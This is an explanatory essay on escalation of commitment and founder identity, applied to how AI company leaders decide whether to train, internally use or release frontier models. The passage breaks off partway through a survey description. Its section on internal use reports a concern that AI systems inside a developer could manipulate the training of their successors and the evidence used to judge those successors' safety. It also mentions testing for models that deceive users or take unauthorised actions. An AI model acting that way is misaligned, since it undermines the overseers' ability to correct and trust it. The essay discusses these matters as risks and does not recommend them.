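# Escalation of commitment in mission-driven technology founders and AGI safety decisions

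## What escalation of commitment is and where AI release decisions come in

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more money, time or effort into a chosen course of action after evidence has turned against it. Psychologists and management researchers have studied it since the 1970s. *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do*, by the management researcher Dustin Sleesman, gives the examples of entrepreneurs who hold on to failing ventures, government agencies that keep funding weak programmes, and Everest climbers who must decide whether to press on through bad weather. The leaders of the largest artificial intelligence companies now face similar choices. They have spent years and billions of dollars on building ever more capable systems, and some of the safety evidence is bad.

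### The parts of the definition

The climber chose to try for the summit, and she has spent weeks and a good deal of money getting to the high camp. Then the forecast worsens. This is negative feedback, meaning evidence that a course of action is failing or causing harm. The weather may still clear, so she cannot be sure how things will go, and nobody is forcing her to continue.

The term "escalation of commitment" applies only when someone has made an earlier choice, has already spent resources on it, has received negative feedback, is uncertain of success and is free to stop. A soldier ordered to climb a mountain is not free to stop, so his continuing shows little about his commitment. If a climber knew whether he could reach the summit, he would have nothing to weigh.

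Even then, going on counts as escalation only if a fresh look would favour stopping or changing course. Many experiments use a looser test. In the exercise that Barry Staw introduced in 1976, participants run an imaginary company, and researchers treat putting more money into an earlier pick after bad results as the error itself, as *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) describes. That shortcut is risky, since more money is sometimes the right response to bad results. (De-escalation is the reverse process: reducing, redirecting or ending commitment to a course that no longer deserves it.)

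Negative feedback can take forms other than financial loss. Sleesman describes research on an English hospital that continued unsafe practices for more than a decade despite patient complaints, rising mortality and outside investigations. Its staff paid attention to good news and dismissed signs of error. In AI, the relevant feedback is likewise mostly non-financial, consisting of bad safety results and incidents, and it can arrive while sales are booming.

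### The forward-looking rule

A fresh assessment would support continuing a project only if its expected (probability-weighted) future benefit exceeds its expected future cost. Sunk costs, meaning money, time or effort already spent that can't be recovered, should not count because they are the same whether the project continues or ends.

Suppose a company has spent $900 million on a project, and spending another $100 million would give it a 40% chance of earning $200 million. The expected return is 0.4 × $200 million, or $80 million, which is less than the additional $100 million, so the company should stop. If the chance of success were 60%, the expected return would be $120 million and the company should continue, even though the sunk cost is the same.

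| Chance of success | Expected return on the next $100 million | Expected loss on the whole project if the company continues | Loss if it stops now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | $80 million | $920 million | $900 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $900 million | $900 million |
| 60% | $120 million | $880 million | $900 million |

The company should spend the extra money if the project has a 60% chance of success, even though the project will lose at least $800 million whatever happens. If the chance is 40%, the company should abandon the project, even though it will have nothing to show for $900 million. People find both conclusions hard to accept.

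The calculation for a real project includes more factors. Stopping can also cost money. If cancelling contracts would cost $30 million, then at 40% the company does better to continue, since continuing leaves it $20 million worse off on average and stopping leaves it $30 million worse off. The $100 million also has other uses, and whatever it would earn elsewhere is a cost of continuing. The $900 million already spent is never itself a reason to continue, but it can matter indirectly. It may have bought a nearly finished plant, which lowers the remaining bill, and how it was spent is evidence about the odds of success. A manager who has missed four deadlines should be less confident of meeting the fifth.

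The hard part is estimating the 40%. Someone attached to the project may estimate 60% from the same evidence, apply the rule correctly, and still get the wrong answer.

For the experiments in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, psychologists built a computer game on the rules of poker because its odds can be calculated. A player has up to 310 points to bet in each round and bets rising amounts, from 10 points to 160, to reveal shared cards one at a time. A player who quits keeps the points not yet bet. A player who stays to the end gets back twice the total bet for a win and nothing for a loss. Before the last card, the player has already bet 150 points and must bet 160 more to see it. Quitting saves 160 points and winning brings 620, so (leaving aside rare ties) betting is right whenever the chance of winning is above about 26%. A player with a 30% chance should therefore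 bet, despite losing seven times in ten.

Those seven losses are bad outcomes of a good decision. A player who pays at 10% and wins has still made a bad decision. Judging a decision means looking at what the person knew, or could have found out, when making it. A player can also make the opposite mistake of quitting while the odds still favour going on. An AI company that shelves a safe and useful model out of vague unease has made that mistake, and people who would have benefited from the model go without it.

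Three other things can look like escalation from outside:

- Justified persistence is going on after bad news because the forward-looking sum still favours it. Defenders of long, expensive technology programmes often say that this is what they are doing, and sometimes they are right.
- Overconfidence is thinking the odds better than they are. A person can be overconfident before spending anything, whereas escalation needs a history, though a long investment in a project may well feed the overconfidence.
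- Fraud is deceiving others for gain. A person who escalates may sincerely believe in the project, and a person who commits fraud may know perfectly well that it has failed. One founder can do both, for instance by lying to investors to buy time for a product she still believes in.

### How AI companies build and test a model

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, gets its abilities from training. Computers first adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Several of the companies that build frontier models are aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The first line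 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety rules of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

Engineers do not write a model's abilities in by hand, so they have to test for them afterwards. Some tests check for dangerous capabilities, such as whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network. Others look for misalignment, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend, such as deceiving users or taking unauthorised actions. Depending on the results, a company may add safeguards. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor how people use it, limit what it can access, or tighten security to keep the model from being stolen.

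Most leading developers have written safety frameworks, which set out how test results should lead to safeguards. Twelve companies had published one by the time of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The frameworks center on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous capability at which a company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. OpenAI has two, called "High" and "Critical". A model at High significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at Critical opens a new route to such harm with no ready precedent. If a model reaches Critical before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards for that level, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development. This is a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance under which a company halts a project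 or withholds a release.

OpenAI tests a model in stages to decide whether it has crossed a threshold. It starts with automated tests, setting indicative scores beforehand, and runs them on a version of the model that rarely refuses, to see what a determined attacker might extract. If the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, wants more evidence, "deep dives" follow, which may include attacks by human experts or laboratory studies by outsiders. OpenAI treats the measured capability as a lower bound because better tools may later draw more out of the same model. The final decision on whether the model has crossed the threshold is a holistic judgement, which leaves room for both honest disagreement and wishful thinking.

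In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to reach the Critical threshold, which it did in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

### The three go/no-go points

A go/no-go decision is a decision to proceed or hold back at a set point. A frontier model has three such points: training, use inside the company, and public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) has the same three stages.

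**Training.** *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns that risks now emerge during development, before a model is released. With earlier models the danger came roughly at release, which is when people outside the field still tend to picture it. A model in training may already run code and use tools, and if its containment fails it can affect outside systems. Training also involves more than one decision, since a company can halt a run midway, shrink it or postpone the next one.

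In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, after a security incident and early signs of Astra's abilities, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published that account on August 18. In late September, the company went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Of the three points, training is probably the closest to the textbook case of escalation, because the bad news can come after much of the money for a run has been spent but before the product exists.

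**Internal use.** A company's own staff may use a model to write code and do research before the public sees it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows the company to approve a model for continued development and internal use if the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. The danger at this stage comes more from the model's position inside the company than from malicious customers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, worries in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that AI systems used heavily inside a major AI company could have the opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained, and even the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Outsiders also see little of this stage. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish a risk analysis after it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or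 runaway research acceleration than the models it has already analysed in public.

In a **public release**, the company opens the model to customers or publishes its weights (the numbers that training produced) so that anyone can run a copy. The company can withdraw a service that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies of the weights. The forward-looking rule still applies. Suppose a release would earn $2 billion and carries a 1% chance of $300 billion in damage. The expected damage is $3 billion, so the developer should hold the model back. But most of that damage would fall on other people, so a company that counts only its own losses could release the model anyway. There would be a 99% chance of no damage, in which case the decision would seem to have been right.

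Who makes these decisions depends on the company, but the chief executive has a central role at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's chief executive or a designee makes the go/no-go decisions on deployment, including for some systems that only staff will use, and accepts the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive can reject them or decide without the group. The board can reverse a decision. It is less clear from outside who makes decisions about training. OpenAI did not say who ordered the August pause, and it announced in the same post that it would revise the framework.

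At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They judge whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and decide the resulting development and deployment plans. The board and a separate governing trust normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway.

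Sam Altman at OpenAI and Dario Amodei at Anthropic both helped found the companies they run. When either of them weighs bad news about his company's course, he is judging a course he chose himself and has spent much of his working life on. That does not make him wrong about any particular model. A founder may understand the technology better than anyone who could overrule him, and may have started the company because the risks worried him. The question is whether someone who has built a life around reaching AGI can judge fairly, at each of the three points, when to stop. No study has measured escalation in the leaders of AI companies, so any answer has to draw on research about other people and on what these leaders have done in public.

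## Why people keep investing in a failing choice

One of the oldest questions in escalation research is whether people judge a course of action less fairly because they chose it themselves. But having made the choice is only one of several reasons they might keep putting money into a failing project. Most of the evidence comes from short exercises in which students or online volunteers play a manager with imaginary money.

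### Defending an earlier decision

Self-justification is the motive to show oneself and others that an earlier decision was right. Stopping a project means admitting that starting it was a mistake. Investing more money postpones that admission, and if the project recovers, nobody has to make it. If this motive drives escalation, the person who made the original choice should be more willing to keep investing than someone who inherited it.

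Staw tested that prediction in *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976) with 240 business students. Each played a finance executive at an invented company whose profits had been falling. Half of the students chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, should get an extra $10 million for research. They then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or sunk further, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. The other half read that a different executive had made the first choice, saw the same kinds of results and divided the same $20 million. On average, the division that had received the first $10 million got these amounts:

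| Who made the first choice | Chosen division did well | Chosen division did badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The student | $9.18 million | $13.07 million |
| Another executive | $8.35 million | $9.43 million |

Only the students who had picked the division themselves and then watched it fail gave it more than $10 million, which would have been an even split. They gave it $3.64 million more than students who had inherited a failing division, a difference called the responsibility effect.

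Nobody can calculate the right amount to give a fictional division, so researchers treat people who did not make the first choice as a more or less impartial standard, as Schultze (2012) explains. This standard is reasonable but imperfect, since a newcomer may enjoy rejecting a predecessor's choice. Even the newcomers in Staw's data gave slightly more to a failing division than to a successful one, perhaps because they thought it needed the money. Staw also inferred the wish to justify oneself from where the money went, rather than measuring it directly.

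### Money already spent

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) examined the effect of prior spending, regardless of who decided on it. In a field experiment, the ticket seller at Ohio University's theatre randomly charged the first 60 buyers of season tickets $15, $13 or $8. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who had bought as couples and counted the other 54 people's ticket stubs after each play. Over the first five plays, people who had paid the full $15 used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 for those who had paid $13 and 3.29 for those who had paid $8. All of them could see the same plays, so the price they had paid should not have affected how many they attended.

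Textbooks often cite this experiment, but the result is fragile. The differences were statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a gap only in the predicted direction, and would not have been on the usual two-sided test. A $7 discount also had no more effect than a $2 discount, which is odd if the size of the sunk cost drives attendance. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

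Questionnaires produced much larger effects. In the best-known one, participants imagined running an airline that had put $10 million into a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a faster and cheaper plane of the same kind. Of 48 participants, 41 (85%) would have spent the last 10% of the funds to finish. Other participants faced the same rival, but their company had not yet started, and an employee proposed spending its last $1 million of research funds on the same kind of plane. Only 10 of 60 (17%) agreed. In case people had assumed that a $1 million plane would be shoddy, Arkes and Blumer repeated the question with a $10 million project, and again 10 of 60 agreed.

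People who had already spent the money also gave the plane a higher chance of financial success, 41% on average, compared with 34% for people who had not. A gap like that can be enough to make continuing look worthwhile based on future costs and returns alone. Some of the optimism may be justified, though, because a plane that engineers have nearly finished carries less technical risk than one an employee has only suggested.

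Most of the effect remained when participants had no decision of their own to defend. Arkes and Blumer rewrote the story so that participants judged a company called Acme from outside. In this version, 37 of 58 (64%) would finish the plane, and 2 of 37 (5%) would start one. Involvement made people more willing to finish, but without it the gap between finishing and starting shrank only from 69 percentage points to 58.

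Another of their comparisons casts doubt on the sunk cost explanation. Participants imagined having paid for two ski trips on the same weekend, one for $100 and one for $50, and expecting to enjoy the cheaper trip more. Just over half chose the $100 trip. But when a different group imagined winning a free trip to either place, and learned that the trips were worth $100 and $50, about half chose the $100 trip too. This group had no cost to recoup, so perhaps the higher price made the trip look better.

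Arkes and Blumer think people keep investing in a failing choice because they hate to appear wasteful. They asked participants to imagine they had bought two identical frozen dinners, one for $3 and the other for $5, and could eat only one. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 dinner.

Later work supports the general finding but qualifies it. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) pooled 98 results from studies between 1976 and 2013 and found clear evidence of a sunk-cost effect. Its size depended on whether people were using something they had already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, or deciding whether to pay more to continue a project. Only the second kind of decision can be escalation. The effect was especially strong among students and young people, who are the participants in much of the research.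 Familiarity with economics did not reliably protect people from it.

Some of the realistic tests that Roth and colleagues review found no sunk cost effect. When Ashraf and colleagues sold a water purifier to households in Zambia at different prices, those who paid more did not use it more. Most players in a computer treasure hunt by Friedman and colleagues ignored what they had spent on sailing to an island when deciding whether to keep digging there. In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated an earlier experiment with 821 people and found different effects for time and money, so results about money may not apply to years already spent.

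### Gambling to escape a loss

In 1986 the management scholar Glen Whyte proposed an explanation of escalation that doesn't assume people want to justify their earlier choices. He drew on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's description of how people choose under risk. People judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point, usually where they started, and each further dollar of loss hurts a little less than the one before. Someone who has already lost a lot would therefore suffer little more from another loss but feel great relief at breaking even.

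A manager who has lost $4 million can accept the loss or stake another $4 million on a 47% chance of getting all $8 million back. The expected return is $3.76 million, less than the stake, so she should stop. But Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that the pain of a loss grows roughly with the amount raised to the power 0.88, so losing $8 million hurts only about 1.84 times as much as losing $4 million. If accepting the $4 million loss has a pain of 1, gambling has an expected pain of 0.53 × 1.84, or about 0.98, so she gambles. She would have refused the same bet before she had lost anything, because by the same estimates a loss weighs more than twice as much as an equal gain.

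On these figures, the curve alone would keep her going only until the chance of recovery fell below about 46%, slightly under the break-even chance of 50%. To explain why people pursue hopeless projects, prospect theory needs two further tendencies: people overrate small chances, and they find a certain loss especially painful. Stopping makes the loss certain, and Arkes and Blumer use this to explain why so many people would finish the radar plane.

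Whyte's prospect theory account and self-justification theory lead to different predictions about what happens when a new manager takes over a failing project. If people escalate to defend their own decisions, she should judge her predecessor's project dispassionately. If they escalate because losses are painful, she may gamble just as he would have, provided she counts his losses as her own. The predictions also differ when the original manager writes the money off and treats today as the starting point. His urge to gamble should fade under prospect theory but not under self-justification, because he still made a bad decision and everyone knows it.

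The Acme result supports Whyte's prospect theory explanation, since outsiders wanted to finish the plane too. Staw's result supports self-justification, because students who inherited a failing division did not favour it. But Staw's exercise is a poor test of prospect theory, because the students only divided money between two divisions and never chose between a certain loss and a gamble. *Escalating Commitment To Failing Financial Decisions* (Morgan and Hansen, 2006) compared the two theories after removing differences in how the scenarios framed the choice for different groups. Prospect theory then predicted escalation better, at least in the context tested. Both motives could operate in the same person.

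### Nearness to the finish and the urge to act

The radar plane was 90% complete, so the participants who wanted to continue may have been thinking more about finishing it than about the money already spent. The two are hard to separate, because a project that has used up most of its budget is usually close to its goal. In *The Effect of Goal Distance on Goal Value and Escalation of Commitment*, Ting (2009) argues that apparent escalation may come from closeness to the goal and from people's search for information about the payoff, rather than from sunk costs. In an earlier experiment by Garland, which Roth and colleagues describe, participants' willingness to allocate more money rose linearly with the share of the budget already spent, a result that is consistent with either explanation.

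Being close to finishing a project biases people only when they value finishing for its own sake. An example would be paying $1 million to complete a plane that nobody will buy.

People also seem to want to take some action, any action, after bad news. In a study by Zeelenberg and colleagues (2002), 78% of participants thought that a football coach who changed his lineup and lost would feel more regret than one who kept the same lineup and lost. When participants learned that both teams had also lost their previous match, only 31% thought so.

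Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, applied this idea to a version of the radar project. Participants played a vice president who had started the project, spent $5 million of an expected $10 million and then seen a rival launch a better design. In one version, the project would close unless they authorised the next budget, and in the other, it would continue unless they ordered a stop. Participants rated their willingness to continue from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, with students in Hong Kong, the average was 57 when continuing required action and 40 when stopping required action.

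Across four experiments, the pooled difference was d = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53), where d is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The effect is modest, and the differences were smaller in the later experiments than in the first. It is still surprising, because most people would guess that a project on autopilot is harder to stop.

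Feldman and Wong suggest that the classic experiments may have encouraged escalation by presenting it as an action, spending more money. Their data only weakly support this. Their third experiment included a neutral version that, like the original radar-plane question, did not label either option as action. It produced an average of 42, close to the 39 when stopping was labeled as the action and well below the 50 when continuing was.

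### Regret in both directions

A manager can regret either persisting too long or giving up just before a project would have succeeded. Wong and Kwong (2007), in *The Role of Anticipated Regret in Escalation of Commitment*, found that people escalated more when they could expect to regret withdrawing. This held beyond any effect of responsibility for the first decision, so a person with no earlier decision to justify may still fear quitting too soon.

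In *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (2026), Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester asked where such fears come from. They ran two experiments with a total of 302 innovation managers, rather than students. The managers' previous mistake was either sticking with a project that failed or dropping one that turned out to be promising. They then had to decide whether to continue a new project that was failing.

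Managers who had stuck with a failure expected more regret from continuing, which made them escalate less. Those who had dropped a winner expected more regret from stopping, which made them escalate more. But both patterns depended on personality. The first appeared among managers who cared less about duties and avoiding losses, and the second among those who cared more about ideals and gains. Each experiment had about 150 managers, so these conditional effects should be replicated in larger samples before anyone relies on them. The broader idea that people carry lessons from one project to the next is more plausible. Nickel and colleagues review an earlier experiment by Bragger and colleagues (2003), in which past success delayed people's exit from a failing venture, particularly when the feedback was ambiguous.

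### The reward for staying the course

Leaders who quit can also lose other people's trust. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) got the idea for *Staying the Course* from executives they taught, who defended their own escalation by saying that abandoning a commitment hurts leaders politically, which textbook models leave out. The researchers recruited 3,888 people for three preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analysis plans fixed in advance, and kept the 2,620 who passed the comprehension questions.

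In the first experiment, participants read about a chief executive whose product was 90% complete when a rival launched a better one. They rated an executive who finished the product higher on integrity and goodwill than one who stopped (d ≈ 0.4 for each). Ratings of ability differed less.

In the second experiment, participants received a small bonus and could send any part of it to a person who had supposedly made the executive's choice. The researchers would triple the amount sent, and the recipient could return some of it, so sending money was a sign of trust. Participants sent 60% of the bonus to someone who had continued and 47% to someone who had stopped.

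In the third experiment, participants made the choice themselves. Those who continued went on to return slightly more money to their partners than those who did not (35% against 31%), so the trust was partly justified. The researchers told some participants that their partner would see the choice and might reward it, and told others that it would stay private. This made no detectable difference to how many continued.

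The experiments show that observers reward persistence. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed this lesson so thoroughly that they persist even when nobody is watching. That may be right, but the data fit equally well with people persisting for reasons unrelated to reputation. The experiments also involved small sums and partners who met only once.

If the reward is real, it complicates the definition of escalation. Under the forward-looking rule, a leader who would lose trust by stopping has to count that future loss. Continuing for this reason may be sensible for the leader but harm the people who fund the project or bear its risks.

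### Which causes have the most support

Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, pooled research on escalation to compare its proposed causes. Their review covered more than 160 studies, according to Jackson, Howes and colleagues (2018), in *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*. Ego threat, meaning a danger to the decision-maker's reputation or self-regard, was one of the strongest predictors of escalation. Sleesman and colleagues also found strong evidence for money and time already spent, and support for personal expertise, confidence, anticipated regret and responsibility for the first decision.

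They concluded that self-justification should be central to explaining escalation because it can account for many of these results. I'm not convinced that the list is enough to establish this.

Money already spent also increases escalation under Whyte's account, and fear of regret can hold back someone who has nothing to defend. Many of the pooled studies were also done when researchers rarely preregistered studies and journals preferred positive results, so the pooled effects are probably overestimates. There was least evidence on social and organisational causes, which Sleesman and colleagues thought researchers had neglected.

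Most experiments stop after a single decision, whereas real projects produce bad news repeatedly. Jackson and colleagues gave 110 undergraduates up to five decisions on the radar project, with further disappointing reports along the way. After the initial investment, an estimated 98% continued at the first opportunity to quit and 68% at the fourth. Most of the students were still investing at the end. Those who continued became angrier and less confident, and lower confidence made them more likely to quit at the next decision.

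### Whether the responsibility effect holds up

Staw's finding has had mixed support since 1976. Singer and Singer (1986) repeated the part of his exercise in which participants choose a division that then does badly. Escalation should be easiest to see there, but they found none. Depending on personality, participants either cut the chosen division's funds or gave both divisions similar amounts. Schoorman and Holahan (1996), in *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior*, did find escalation among 257 undergraduates. Responsibility and bad results both increased it, but neither was necessary.

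The clearest failure to replicate Staw's result is *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek et al., 2021). With 365 participants, about 50% more than Staw had, the study found no evidence of escalation. Participants put more money into the more promising projects. Skill with numbers and reflective thinking made no difference, so careful thinkers do not appear to have masked an effect among the others.

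FORRT's online record of replications, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists that failure alongside a mixed 2022 result from Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, who studied whether changing the decision-maker reduces escalation. The newest direct test, the preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

Few researchers have tested the effect of responsibility with real consequences. In a 1998 experiment by Kirby and Davis, participants solved anagrams using a set strategy. People who had chosen the failing strategy themselves invested more money in continuing with it. This single experiment gives some support to Staw's idea.

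These results suggest that, in some settings, people probably do find it somewhat harder to abandon a choice they made themselves. The effect is too unreliable to support the argument that a chief executive who chose a course will therefore misjudge the evidence against it. There is better evidence that people favour projects that have already absorbed a lot of money and are close to completion, including projects they did not start, so a hired successor at an AI company would be susceptible too.

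Staw's exercise may miss a way in which founders differ from other managers, because his students had picked a division only a few minutes earlier and had no reason to care about it. In two experiments with 208 people, summarised by Nickel and colleagues, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared goals that people had set for themselves, been assigned or inherited. Escalation was highest for the self-set goals and lowest for the inherited ones, and responsibility did not explain the difference.

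## How founders' identity and sense of mission affect persistence

A founder has usually picked her venture's goal, worked on it for years and told the people she knows about it. Researchers describe her attachment with two overlapping concepts. Founder identity is the part of her self-image that depends on the venture or its mission. Psychological ownership is the feeling that the venture is "mine", regardless of how much of it she legally owns.

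Both ideas suggest that founders should find it unusually hard to stop. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and surveys of people who run small firms. These can show that a founder kept going, but rarely that a fresh assessment would have favoured stopping, so the persistence they record may not be escalation.

### How a company becomes part of its founder

People develop psychological ownership of something by controlling it, getting to know it well and investing themselves in it, according to research that Michael Silla (2020) reviews in his University of Victoria dissertation, *Cleaning up the big muddy*. A founder decides what the company does, knows it in detail, and puts her own ideas and time into it. Employees do some of this too, but she does all of it from the first day. Selling shares doesn't undo this, so she may still feel that the company is hers after investors have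 bought most of it.

A founder can come to see her company's growth as proof of her own ability, and to introduce herself by its name. Cardon and colleagues noted in 2005 that founders often describe their ventures as their children. In *Becoming a Founder*, Ha Hoang and Javier Gimeno treat founding a company as a change of role, and argue that a founder's persistence depends partly on how central the new role becomes to her identity.

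When a founder sees her company's performance as evidence about herself, bad news about the company is also bad news about her. Chng, Alvarez and Rodgers (2014), in *Founder Identity Threat*, define a founder identity threat as an experience that could harm the meaning of the founder identity or the founder's ability to act on it. A failed product might harm the meaning for a founder who thought of herself as someone who builds things that work. Losing control of the board would stop her from acting as a founder at all. Both can happen at once, because many investment contracts give investors control if a venture misses its financial targets. Chng and colleagues argue that the severity of the threat depends on how the founder appraises the event and how much support she has from others, but their paper is theoretical and has no data.

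Events that nobody blames on a founder, such as an investor's change of heart, can still threaten her identity. This differs from self-justification as Staw described it, in which a manager defends a decision he made. Joel Brockner and colleagues linked identity to escalation in 1986, when they studied people who received feedback with negative implications for their self-identity.

### Four ways to respond to the threat

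When bad news threatens founders, they can deny or avoid it, reinterpret it, put in more effort, or withdraw. Two interview studies contain examples of all four responses. *A Part of, or Apart from, Me?* (Crosina, Pratt and Lifshitz, 2024) followed 29 first-time founders for three years. *Business failure and entrepreneur experiences of passion* (Walsh and Cunningham, 2023) is based on interviews with Irish technology founders whose firms had closed.

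Founders can be open about avoiding bad news. One founder, whom Crosina and colleagues call Chad, had spread his work over many projects and said that when one was going badly, he didn't want to think about it. Another, Mika, reinterpreted his setbacks. He had lost an investor and heard that his mismanagement was holding back growth, and he attributed both problems to causes outside his control. Such reinterpretation isn't always self-deception, because investors do sometimes pull out for their own reasons.

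Oisín, one of the Irish founders, chose to try harder. His business was in trouble from the first day, but he was committed to the idea and kept going for what he later thought was a year too long. Harvey withdrew, consoling himself that he had lost one venture and was already putting all his efforts into the next.

More effort is the response closest to escalation, though avoidance can also lead to escalation if nobody else is watching the results. Reinterpretation gives founders a reason to change the product if they conclude that customers dislike this version, but a reason to carry on if they conclude that customers aren't ready yet. *The Pivot*, by Matthew Grimes, describes how founders resist revising ideas that they see as part of themselves, even when the feedback is meant to make the idea more viable. Silla borrows Grimes's contrast between "scientific" founders, who expect to change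 course after a rejection, and "visionary" ones. Both kinds may be equally devoted to their companies.

### Psychological distance and two kinds of passion

Crosina and colleagues recruited their founders at a shared workspace where one of the researchers worked part-time. At the first interview, none of the founders had full-time employees or outside funding. The researchers interviewed all but two of them three times, about 9 to 12 months apart.

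All 29 founders identified strongly with their ventures, so the strength of the bond couldn't explain why they reacted so differently to similar problems. Crosina and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call psychological distance. Some founders described themselves through their particular company and its daily work, such as writing its code or enrolling its customers. "TechCo is Bob. Bob is TechCo," one of them said. Others described themselves as entrepreneurs, people who create businesses, and saw this company as their current one. The researchers compare the bond to a rope that was thick for every founder but short for some and long for others.

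Founders on a short rope took setbacks personally. Fannie, whose former customers were threatening lawsuits, felt every success and failure as her own. Founders on a long rope worried about the business instead. When Ben struggled to raise money, he feared that the company would close.

By the third round of interviews, the close founders had distanced themselves from their businesses, had begun calling them "projects" in a portfolio, and had diversified. Chad explained that with so many projects he could not fail. The distant founders had grown closer to theirs, often comparing the venture to a child, and had specialised. Mika cut about twelve combinations of product and colour to one, giving up about 80% of his potential revenue.

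The founders who felt that they were their companies hedged instead of putting everything into the original plan, while the more detached founders concentrated their bets. A simple theory of identity and escalation would not predict this. Italo, one of the detached founders, said that he never looks back and stops only when something is finished. Detachment seems to make bad news hurt less, but that doesn't necessarily make it easier to quit.

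The study did not measure whether these choices were wise, and the researchers judged each founder's distance using the same interviews in which the founder described the setbacks. Its findings also seem slightly at odds with *Founder role identity and firms strategic responses to crises* (2025), which looked at high-technology firms and found that crises led founders to commit more strongly to their identities rather than change them. The two results may be compatible, because the founders in the workspace changed how they pictured their companies but identified with them as strongly at the end as at the beginning.

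Walsh and Cunningham approached the same problem through passion, using a distinction that psychologist Robert Vallerand and colleagues introduced in 2003. People with harmonious passion have freely chosen an activity, fit it in with the rest of their lives, and can stop when it does more harm than good. When passion is obsessive, people feel compelled to continue because their self-esteem or acceptance by others depends on the activity. A founder who works long hours may have either kind of passion.

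The researchers wrote to 203 founders of Irish information technology and telecommunications firms that had closed within about five years. Thirty agreed to an interview. Seven showed clear signs of harmonious passion and seven of obsessive passion, while the other 16 showed a mixture of the two or no obvious passion. The harmonious founders identified with the process of starting businesses, while the obsessive ones identified with their particular firm. Oscar, one of the obsessive founders, blamed vanity and ego for keeping his firm open, and thought that closing six months earlier would have saved time and money.

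| | Harmonious passion | Obsessive passion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders | 7 | 7 |
| What they identified with | Starting businesses | The particular firm |
| Typical account of the failure | Moved on to the next project | Kept going too long |
| Average life of the firm | 45.6 months | 42.6 months |

The last row doesn't fit the theory well, because the obsessive founders' firms closed slightly sooner. Perhaps those firms were weaker and should have closed sooner still. With seven founders in each group, the difference means little either way, so the only evidence that the obsessive founders stayed too long is their own hindsight. The reasoning is also partly circular, because the researchers used persistence as one sign of obsessive passion. And they chose only people who were directors of another active company, so they missed anyone who had left business altogether after failing.

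A founder may also cling to a role rather than to a company. In *Where does the heart lie?*, Kakarika, Biniari and colleagues (2022) divide a founder's work into inventing, founding and developing a business, and propose that obsessively passionate founders let one of these roles crowd out the others. A founder obsessed with inventing, for example, might keep inventing when the company needs someone to run it. The model has not been tested on data, but if it is right, a founder could easily drop a failing product and still be unable to stop building.

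### Whether ownership raises commitment after bad results

Silla set out to test this directly by adapting Staw's design to real entrepreneurs. He expected psychological ownership to raise commitment most when a venture was doing badly. He planned to follow founders over time, but so many dropped out that he had to rely on a single survey. He approached 40 business incubators and accelerators. Four agreed to help, and he received 37 responses through them. A centre that advises entrepreneurs brought in another 34. He recruited the remaining 158 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, and paid them $2 each.

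Participants rated statements such as "This is my company" from 1 to 7. For commitment, they rated how much effort they would put in, how much they cared about the company's fate, how much the company inspired them, and whether they intended to continue. They also answered one question about how the venture had performed against expectations over the previous 18 months.

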